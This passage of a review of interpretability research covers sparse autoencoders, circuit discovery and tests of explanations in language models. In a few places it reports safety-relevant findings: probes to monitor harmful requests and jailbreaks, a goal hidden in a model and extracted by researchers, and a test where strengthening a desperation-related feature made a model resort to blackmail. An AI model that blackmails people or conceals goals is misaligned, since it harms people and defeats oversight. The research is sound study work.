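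Suppose $x = (3, 4)$, the offsets are zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct $x$ exactly by using the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or the third with strength 5. The penalty is $7\lambda$ with two directions and $5\lambda$ with one, so training favours the single direction. The autoencoder can reduce the loss further by using that direction with a strength $a$ below 5, since $(5-a)^2 + \lambda a$ is smallest at $a = 5 - \lambda/2$.

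| $\lambda$ | Best strength $a$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 |

The sparsity penalty makes feature strengths too small and drops weak features. Later designs mostly avoid the shrinkage by controlling how many features are active instead of how strong they are. TopK autoencoders keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU autoencoders set values below a learned threshold to zero. The loss of weak features is harder to prevent. Sparsity also favours combining features. If (1, 0) means "green" and (0, 1) means "square", the sparsest description of a green square uses a separate direction for green squares, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

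### Early results

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested the method on artificial data in December 2022, in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built vectors from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained autoencoders to reconstruct the vectors. The autoencoders recovered the original directions, provided that $\lambda$ lay within a range of a little under a factor of ten. The researchers had thought that an autoencoder might find a different set of directions that also reconstructed the data well. When $\lambda$ was too small, an autoencoder could reconstruct the vectors well using the wrong directions.

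The results on a six-layer language model were much less clear. The team had no list of true directions to check against, so it compared dictionaries of different sizes, reasoning that two dictionaries were unlikely to agree unless both were right. The dictionaries often differed a lot. The report also estimated, very tentatively, that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing this number, which many readers took too seriously, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training.

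A dictionary with too few features misses some of those in the model, and one with too many may split a real feature into several parts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* suggested choosing the dictionary whose directions and feature strengths together take the least information to write down. This method identified the correct number of features in artificial data with 32 dimensions. That October, however, Bricken and colleagues reported that on real activations the measure did not generally match people's judgements of which features were interpretable. The May update also said that the features often suggested simple hypotheses, but that the team had no convincing evidence that they were the model's own units and not just a convenient way of looking at it.

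Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had more success with two small Pythia models. They scored features automatically. A language model described the text that activated a feature, and a second step used the description to predict the feature's activations on new text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In early layers, features of the residual stream scored much higher than its individual dimensions, random directions, or directions from two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, one of the standard methods did about as well, and in the final layer the features scored little better than any of the alternatives. Many individual scores were low. Of the first five features in one dictionary, the best scored 0.57 and the worst −0.11.

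The team also used activation patching to test whether the features affected the output. In one sentence, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran a second version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and copied feature values from it into the first run. They needed fewer patches to bring the predictions close to the "Vanessa" version with features than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

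### Towards Monosemanticity

Bricken and colleagues chose a simpler model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, so that they could check individual features more thoroughly. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP block, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

To compare features with neurons, one author rated 162 of them without knowing which were which. The rubric gave up to 14 points for how specific the explanation was and how well it fitted both the text that activated the feature and the tokens the feature made more likely. The examples ranged from weak to strong activations. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant that the rater had no hypothesis for a typical neuron. A single rater from the team is weak evidence, but Claude's predictions from written explanations were also more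 accurate for features. Cammarata's 2026 results make it less certain how far the contrast with neurons carries over to larger models.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens where the feature was strongly active and 25% of those where it was most weakly active. No neuron was equivalent to this feature. The neuron whose activity matched it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

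The autoencoder was trained only on activations, so the feature's effect on the model's output was an independent check. When the team removed the feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held it at its maximum while the model continued a list of the numbers 1 to 10, the model produced Arabic script. This is stronger evidence than the ratings, because a feature that merely described the data would not have had these effects. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

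The larger dictionaries also split some features of the smaller ones into several more specific features, which the team called *feature splitting*. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, while the one with 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. Both predicted more base64, but the digit feature gave less weight to another digit coming next, which makes sense because the tokenizer merges adjacent digits into one token. The third fired on strings that decode to readable text, a distinction that surprised the team. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

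### Is there one true list?

Bricken and colleagues wanted features that had describable triggers, had effects matching those triggers, and together accounted for a significant part of what the layer does. The Arabic feature meets the first two requirements well. Many researchers also hoped the dictionary would list the concepts the model itself uses. Feature splitting makes this stronger claim harder to defend, because the number of base64 concepts depends on the dictionary's size.

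The team suggested, as one explanation, that true features come in tight clusters, so a small dictionary gives a coarse summary and a large one gives the details. They also considered that some features might form a continuous family, in which case no number of directions would be correct. The many features for "the" could be real, because a model with one feature for "the" and another for physics could only add their predictions together, while a combined feature can predict the particular nouns that follow "the" in a physics text. Bricken and colleagues thought this was at least part of the explanation. But the sparsity penalty would favour combined features even if the model kept the two separate, as it did with the green square, so the dictionary alone can't show whether the model itself combines them.

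Even where a true list of features exists, an autoencoder may not find it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version of Conjecture's experiment, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When some features were far more common than others, as in real data, three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the data, so the difference did not show in their reconstruction scores.

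### What the error contains

Researchers often measure how much of a layer a dictionary captures by replacing the layer's activations with the reconstructions and running the rest of the model. By this measure, the 4,096-feature dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* preserved 79% of the loss reduction from the MLP block, and the 131,072-feature dictionary preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned that these percentages could be misleading because they expected a long tail of features, with each further gain requiring more features than the last.

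*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) argues that autoencoders trained on all kinds of text fill their limited dictionaries with common, generic patterns. This often leaves a significant amount of linear structure, known as "dark matter", in the reconstruction error. Features may also split up or absorb one another. In absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some cases because a more specific one covers them. O'Neill and colleagues reduced these problems by training on medical text alone, but the resulting dictionary covers only that field.

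The reconstruction error can also contain information that matters for safety. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They measured accuracy by AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On test prompts similar to the training data, probes using the reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than probes using the original activations. The gap grew to 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, where a monitor most needs to work.

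Korznikov and colleagues also checked whether trained autoencoders score better than partly random ones on the usual metrics. In one partly random version, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version explained 79% of the variance in a real model's activations, compared with 85% for ordinary training. Across the tests, the partly random versions scored nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them on targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

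This is a serious problem for the scores, but calling that version "random" is slightly misleading. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other, useful direction, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the model used typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So these autoencoders could still learn a good deal. *Towards Monosemanticity* had included a different control, a transformer with shuffled weights, and found that most of the interpretable features there responded to single tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found that standard quality scores were broadly similar for random and trained transformers. The scores alone therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

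### Production models and practical tests

Laboratories moved to much larger models before these questions were settled. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Adly Templeton and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the team held this feature far above its normal maximum, Claude responded that it was the bridge. The dictionary was still incomplete, as Claude could name every London borough but the team found features for only about 60% of them. OpenAI scaled the method to GPT-4 in the same year.

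The examples were striking, but they didn't show that the method outperformed simpler ones on any practical task. *EIS XIII* (2024), an essay on the work, called the examples cherry-picked and asked for evidence that sparse autoencoders were competitive for diagnosing and debugging models.

Smith and colleagues ran a test of this kind on harmful requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a chatbot to comply, and tested them on others. They also included prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters. They expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

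Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the activations did better, scoring above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the right concepts or whether "harmful intent" was too vague to be a simple combination of a few concepts.

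Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from a wide range of datasets. They deliberately tested difficult conditions, where the method seemed most likely to help, and found no consistent advantage over the baselines. Other groups reported poor results when using sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models and to steer them. Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept the method as a tool.

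In December 2025, the DeepMind team criticized its earlier work more bluntly. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but nobody knew how much a somewhat lower error helped in understanding a model. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether the method could make activations interpretable, and far more from practical tasks. This contributed to a wider change of strategy.

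### Finding what nobody was looking for

The main reply to these results is that a probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what a researcher already suspects. DeepMind researchers accept this in both assessments. In the December one, they credit sparse autoencoders with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know about a person or thing, and with extracting a goal that researchers had hidden in a model.

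The autoencoder also helped expose a flaw in the harmful-request project's own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions while the harmful set consisted entirely of instructions. The team removed this and other accidental differences. Doing so presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understated the autoencoder's usefulness. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets. The case for sparse autoencoders is therefore strongest when researchers don't know what they are looking for, and even then they need to compare the method with alternatives.

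Researchers continue to develop new designs. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn coarse and fine features together, seem to reduce absorption, but they were among the designs that recovered under 10% of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' test. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes a change to training. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites applications such as filtering training data and building search systems.

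Anthropic still uses the method to investigate worrying behaviour in its models, but a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 describe an autoencoder that reads the average of the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation. In one example, a chatbot wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged one's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying the right turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because the ordinary features often contained exact words.

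A feature with a clear label may not do what the label suggests. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 describes two features, from a type of network related to sparse autoencoders, that both fired on text about green and promoted words for green. When researchers suppressed one, the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass changed from green to red. Suppressing the other didn't affect that answer, but it changed the model's answer to a question about the numerical colour code for green. The effects differed because the first feature connected to features in later layers that led to names of colours, while the second connected to ones that led to colour codes.

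The team then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and a random order averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when given examples of text that activated the features. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the tokens the features promoted and their later connections. The team had chosen features that were hard to tell apart, so the scores are weak evidence about typical features, but real audits do involve choosing between similar features. Among several features related to desperation, only one made a model resort to blackmail in a test when the researchers strengthened it.

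## Circuits: how components combine to compute an answer

Anthropic's two features for green had similar labels but different effects, because they connected to different features in later layers. To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers therefore need to know how its parts connect as well as what each represents. A *circuit* is a set of components and their connections that together carry out an identifiable computation.

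*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defined a circuit in a way that later studies adopted. It treated the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a part of this graph responsible for some behaviour. This definition is coarser than the one in the 2020 work on image classifiers, where the nodes were features, because a head counts as one node however many things it represents.

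A list of important components might include ten attention heads that matter for an answer, while a circuit also specifies which of those heads feed into which others. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still gives the answer.

### How one head affects another

Where a head looks and what it copies are separate matters, and earlier heads can affect both. Before normalisation, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

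$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The streams already contain the outputs of earlier heads, so an earlier head can influence a later one in three ways. It can change the query, which determines what the later head looks for. It can change a key, which determines how well a position matches. Or it can change a value, which is the information that the later head copies.

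The simplest well-known circuit, the *induction* circuit, depends on a changed attention key. It continues repeated sequences by predicting B after A B ... A. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which the model should continue with "ley". Here A is "Durs" and B is "ley".

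1. At the first "ley", a *previous token head* attends one position back and copies information about "Durs" into the stream. The stream at "ley" now also records which token came before it.
2. At the second "Durs", an *induction head* in a later layer produces a query for positions that follow "Durs".
3. The key at the first "ley" matches this query, so the induction head attends there.
4. The induction head copies "ley" to the current position, which raises the logit of "ley" as the next token.

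The circuit needs at least two layers, because the key in step 3 contains the output of an earlier head. It can work even if the model never saw the name Dursley in training. Wang and colleagues tested for this kind of behaviour by running GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help to predict the second half, so heads that attend to the right earlier token and promote it must be using the repetition. Anthropic's *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2022, had explored the much broader claim that these heads, which appear abruptly in training, are the main mechanism by which models learn from their prompts.

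### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit that performs a task closer to ordinary language use. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It could do this by finding the names, discarding the repeated one, and outputting the other.

The team studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. On 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, a gap that makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong name.

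To trace the circuit, the team worked backwards from the output using *path patching*. They ran the model on the original sentence but took one head's output from a version with three unrelated names. In ordinary activation patching, such a change affects everything downstream, but path patching holds the other heads at their original values so that the change reaches only a chosen target, such as the logits or a later head's query. The team found 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0.

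| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass the signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
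| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names if the regular name movers fail |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These heads act on the name movers' queries at the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. When the researchers patched all four S-inhibition heads, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The name movers copy names in general. When the researchers passed a name's vector directly through a name mover, that name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

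Induction heads would usually attend to "went", which follows the first "John", and predict "went" again. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads unexpectedly use the induction heads' output as a signal of where the first "John" is. The team tested this by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences, which let them reverse the information about John's position separately from the information about the name itself. Reversing the name information reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position information reduced it to −0.99, so that the model preferred "John". The S-inhibition heads therefore pass on mainly the position of the name to avoid, and to a lesser extent the name itself.

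The role of the negative name movers is less clear. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident in its answer, which would reduce its loss when the answer is wrong.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

The team then scored the circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit $C$ outputs only its average over sentences with three unrelated names. For the whole model $M$, $F(M)$ is 3.56. They proposed three criteria:

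- *Faithfulness*: the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.
- *Completeness*: the circuit and the model should stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small.
- *Minimality*: every head should matter in some situation. For each head $v$, there should be a subset $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ clearly changes the circuit's score.

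The completeness criterion is meant to catch redundancy. If a model contains two separate circuits that can each produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one of them still gets a perfect faithfulness score. Removing that circuit from both the model and the explanation reveals the omission, because the model can still produce the answer using the second circuit, which the explanation lacks.

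There are too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that picked heads one at a time to maximize the gap reached 3.09, almost the entire logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original score.

Comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone proves little. The simpler circuit used 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the negative and backup name movers and the weaker duplicate token and induction heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, slightly better than the full circuit's. However, it failed the easier completeness tests, and both circuits failed when the team searched for bad subsets.

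The explanation predicted a weakness in the model. If the circuit works by detecting repetition, mentioning Mary twice should make the model more likely to answer "John" by mistake. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, and the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it made this mistake only 0.4% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

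The explanation also covers only the attention heads. The team left the MLP blocks running throughout, although disabling all of them after the first layer stopped the model from doing the task. Even so, the circuit became a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies why GPT-2 small fails on some prompts in the same task. It uses this task partly because researchers can compare new findings with the known heads.

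### A circuit that compares numbers

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task that GPT-2 small performs mainly with its MLP blocks. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. They scored it from −1 to 1, taking the total probability of years after the start year minus the total probability of the start year and earlier years. The model scored 0.817.

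For path patching, they used the same sentences with "01" as the last two digits of the start year. Almost any year in the century can follow 1701, so a component that receives this input no longer helps exclude years such as 1715. In the circuit they found, seven heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to "32" and copy it to the final position. The MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 then raise the logits of later years, with layer 8 acting mostly through the other three.

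The score was still 0.727, about 89% of the original, when everything outside this circuit received the "01" sentences. It dropped to −0.366 when the circuit received them and the rest of the model received the real sentences.

No single neuron can make the comparison, because a neuron adds a fixed pattern to the logits and its activation only scales that pattern. The model must promote 33 and above when the start year is 32, but only 76 and above when it is 75, and scaling can't turn one pattern into the other. The sum of several neurons' different patterns can change shape as their activations vary. In the MLP block of layer 10, the combined output of the ten most important neurons already gave a rough version of greater-than.

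The team then tested the circuit on other prompts. It accounted for 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it accounted for only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% after the team added two heads and another MLP block.

The circuit also operated where it shouldn't. The correct completion of "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" is a smaller number, but the model used the same circuit and predicted a larger one. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers. These errors support that conclusion, and a score on the original task would not have revealed them.

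### Automating the search

These studies took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues identified three steps the studies shared: choosing a behaviour and a way to measure it, deciding what counts as a component, and patching repeatedly to remove everything unnecessary. They automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery).

1. Start with the complete graph $G$ of the model and a copy $H$, which will become the circuit.
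2. Go through the nodes of $H$ from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into a node, replace what the edge carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names.
4. Delete the edge permanently if this makes the predictions only slightly worse, and otherwise keep it.

"Slightly worse" means that

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

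where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. ACDC therefore avoided false positives, but it missed about three quarters of the 262 edges in the version of the manual circuit used for comparison. Some of the missing edges may have been unnecessary, since the manual methods were also imperfect.

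On indirect object identification, an eight-minute run of ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. It missed the negative name movers, which ACDC found only at a much lower threshold, where it kept 443 edges and included several heads that the manual study hadn't reported. With logit difference as the metric, ACDC never found the negative name movers, because removing a head that lowers the score looks like an improvement.

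The results depended heavily on such choices. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the edges of known circuits from other edges across many thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the greater-than task, it scored 0.853 with the KL measure and 0.461 with the difference in probabilities. Two tiny transformers built from known programs gave a cleaner test because their true circuits were certain. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted inputs, the method that worked better on language tasks. A researcher studying an unknown circuit would have no correct circuit to compare against when choosing a method.

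The algorithm can also miss redundant routes. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, the algorithm can delete whichever it tests first without changing the answer, but must then keep the other. The remaining edge depends on the order of testing, and the result shows only one of the model's two routes.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

GPT-2 small was tiny even by 2023 standards. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions by giving a letter from A to D.

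Choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice question is a separate skill from knowing the answer. On a standard test, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model picked the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version got 26%, about what guessing would give, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its letter. They studied how Chinchilla gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, not how it recalls the facts.

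Out of about 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks supplied 80% of the direct push towards the correct letter. Copying the outputs of these 45 components from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it.

Each letter comes before its answer text, and tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the residual stream at "B" contains no information about the text of option B. The correct letter heads probably rely on other heads, which the team called "content gatherers". These attend from the last position to the text of the right answer and pass on information that shapes the correct letter heads' queries.

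Lieberum and colleagues next asked what those queries and keys represent. They could compress the part that varies between letters to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron. The averages for four letters can span at most three dimensions once their common mean is subtracted, so the number of dimensions is little evidence of what they represent. The team hypothesized that the dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the prompts.

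| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between options, or no introduction | Little difference |
| Random capital letters as labels | The compressed heads recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers as labels | Chinchilla itself did poorly, and these heads contributed almost nothing |

The hypothesis was therefore only partly right. The heads use something like position in a list, along with something specific to the letters A to D. The explanation also didn't cover most of the circuit before the final stage, individual MLP neurons, or how the model comes to answer with a letter. Two of the strongest components had much less effect in patching experiments than their direct contributions suggested, and the team couldn't explain why.

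The study made a good case that the tools for locating components work on large models, but a weaker case that researchers can understand the components they find. The researchers tried to describe a "correct letter" head in a few lines of code, but the code implied that the labels didn't matter, which was false. A precise description still had to refer to the vectors.

### Do different models learn the same circuits?

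The *universality* hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Without this similarity, every model would have to be analysed from scratch, and circuits in small models would be of limited use. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguished strong universality, in which the same features and circuits appear in every model trained in a similar way, from weak universality, in which models follow the same general principles but apply them differently.

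They tested this on small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. One example is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. A network can represent each number as a rotation, combine the two rotations, and give each possible answer $c$ a logit proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

This is largest when $c$ equals $a + b$ on the clock. The whole number $k$ sets how far each step turns, and since 113 is prime, any $k$ from 1 to 56 gives the right answer. Each value of $k$ in effect gives a separate circuit for the same task, and a network can use several at once.

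Chughtai and colleagues showed that the same method works for any finite group if matrices replace rotations. They examined in detail a network that had learned to combine pairs of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Two of the sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits, and keeping only that part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%.

Networks with different architectures, trained on different groups, consistently used this general method. But networks trained from different random starting points used different sets and numbers of matrices, and learned them in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality and against the strong version. The task is a demanding test of the strong version because it has many equally correct solutions, with little to favor any one of them, whereas language may have fewer.

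There was less evidence from language models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affected the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. A researcher who knows the circuit in one model has some idea of what to look for in another, but still has to check whether the second model uses the same circuit.

### From components to single prompts

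By 2025, researchers could use sparse dictionaries to build circuits from features instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. Anthropic's *attribution graphs* do this for one prompt at a time. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input using a few active features. The graph shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. For the Colosseum prompt, it might connect a feature for the landmark to one for Italy, and both to the logit of "Rome".

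The main limitation of such a graph is that it explains only one example. A connection that matters for the Colosseum may do nothing in another sentence, so one graph doesn't show how the model behaves in general. A transcoder also reproduces its MLP block only approximately, which leaves some of the computation in an error term. The original graphs also treated attention patterns as given, so they didn't explain why a head attended where it did. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, offers tracing that includes attention. Arora and colleagues have since built a tracing method that uses MLP neurons directly instead of a transcoder.

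Reading a circuit from the weights would be more useful, since the weights are the same for every prompt. Anthropic avoided this mainly because of *interference weights*, according to Olah and colleagues. Suppose a feature writes to the residual stream along direction $u$, and the model computes a token's logit by reading along direction $v$. The effective connection between them, or *virtual weight*, is the dot product $u \cdot v$. Because superposition makes directions overlap, many of these products can't be zero. Some of them are interference weights, which connect a feature to an unrelated token.

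Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such weights in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, and a residual stream with 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to a next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It remains because changing it would disturb useful connections that share the same dimensions.

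The team measured two properties of the weights. *Effectiveness* is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, and *helpfulness* is how much the loss rises without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was large but only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Other parts of the model outweighed it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" to second place and left mostly plausible endings in capitals at the top. Some interference remained, because the moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones.

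Deleting the least effective 70% of the model's virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But writing out every connection separately had expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, so the remaining 15% still came to about 50 million. Nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, which is still more than the original model's parameter count.

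This result is discouraging because the model was small and the researchers had features, had a measure of each weight's usefulness, and could use far more computation per parameter than anyone could on a commercial system. Turner and colleagues think that better features would help more than better ways of ranking weights. For example, expressing a simple rule about parts of speech would take a huge number of token-to-token weights.

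Another option is to train a model whose weights are mostly zero from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, November 2025) reported that this produces circuits that hold across prompts and that researchers can explain down to single neurons. At a given size, sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable, although increasing model size improved the trade-off. A later replication, which Turner and colleagues cite, found that the small circuits extracted from these models can be easy to understand yet misrepresent what the model computes.

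## Tests of whether an explanation of a mechanism is correct

The easiest standard for an explanation to meet is plausibility, which requires only that it fit the examples someone has looked at. Prediction is harder because the explanation must also fit new inputs. The account of indirect object identification met this standard when it correctly implied that the model would make mistakes if the indirect object's name appeared twice. But different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so researchers have to intervene on the model to tell them apart. If the model computes an intermediate value described in the explanation, changing that value should change the output as the explanation implies.

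### Neurons that look meaningful

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that an explanation's plausibility is weak evidence that it is correct. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 of the last layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, its top sentences described events and gave their dates. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who saw only one of these collections would have given the neuron a convincing but wrong label.

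Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the team had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets. For random directions in activation space, the figure was 82%. The team attributes this to each dataset occupying its own region of the space, with similar sentences close together within it. The top ten sentences in almost any direction will therefore have something in common.

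The "neurons" in this study were axes of BERT's final output vectors, not hidden units of an MLP block, so the study is weak evidence about MLP neurons. Its advice to check a neuron's label on several datasets applies to both kinds.

### Choices in a patching experiment

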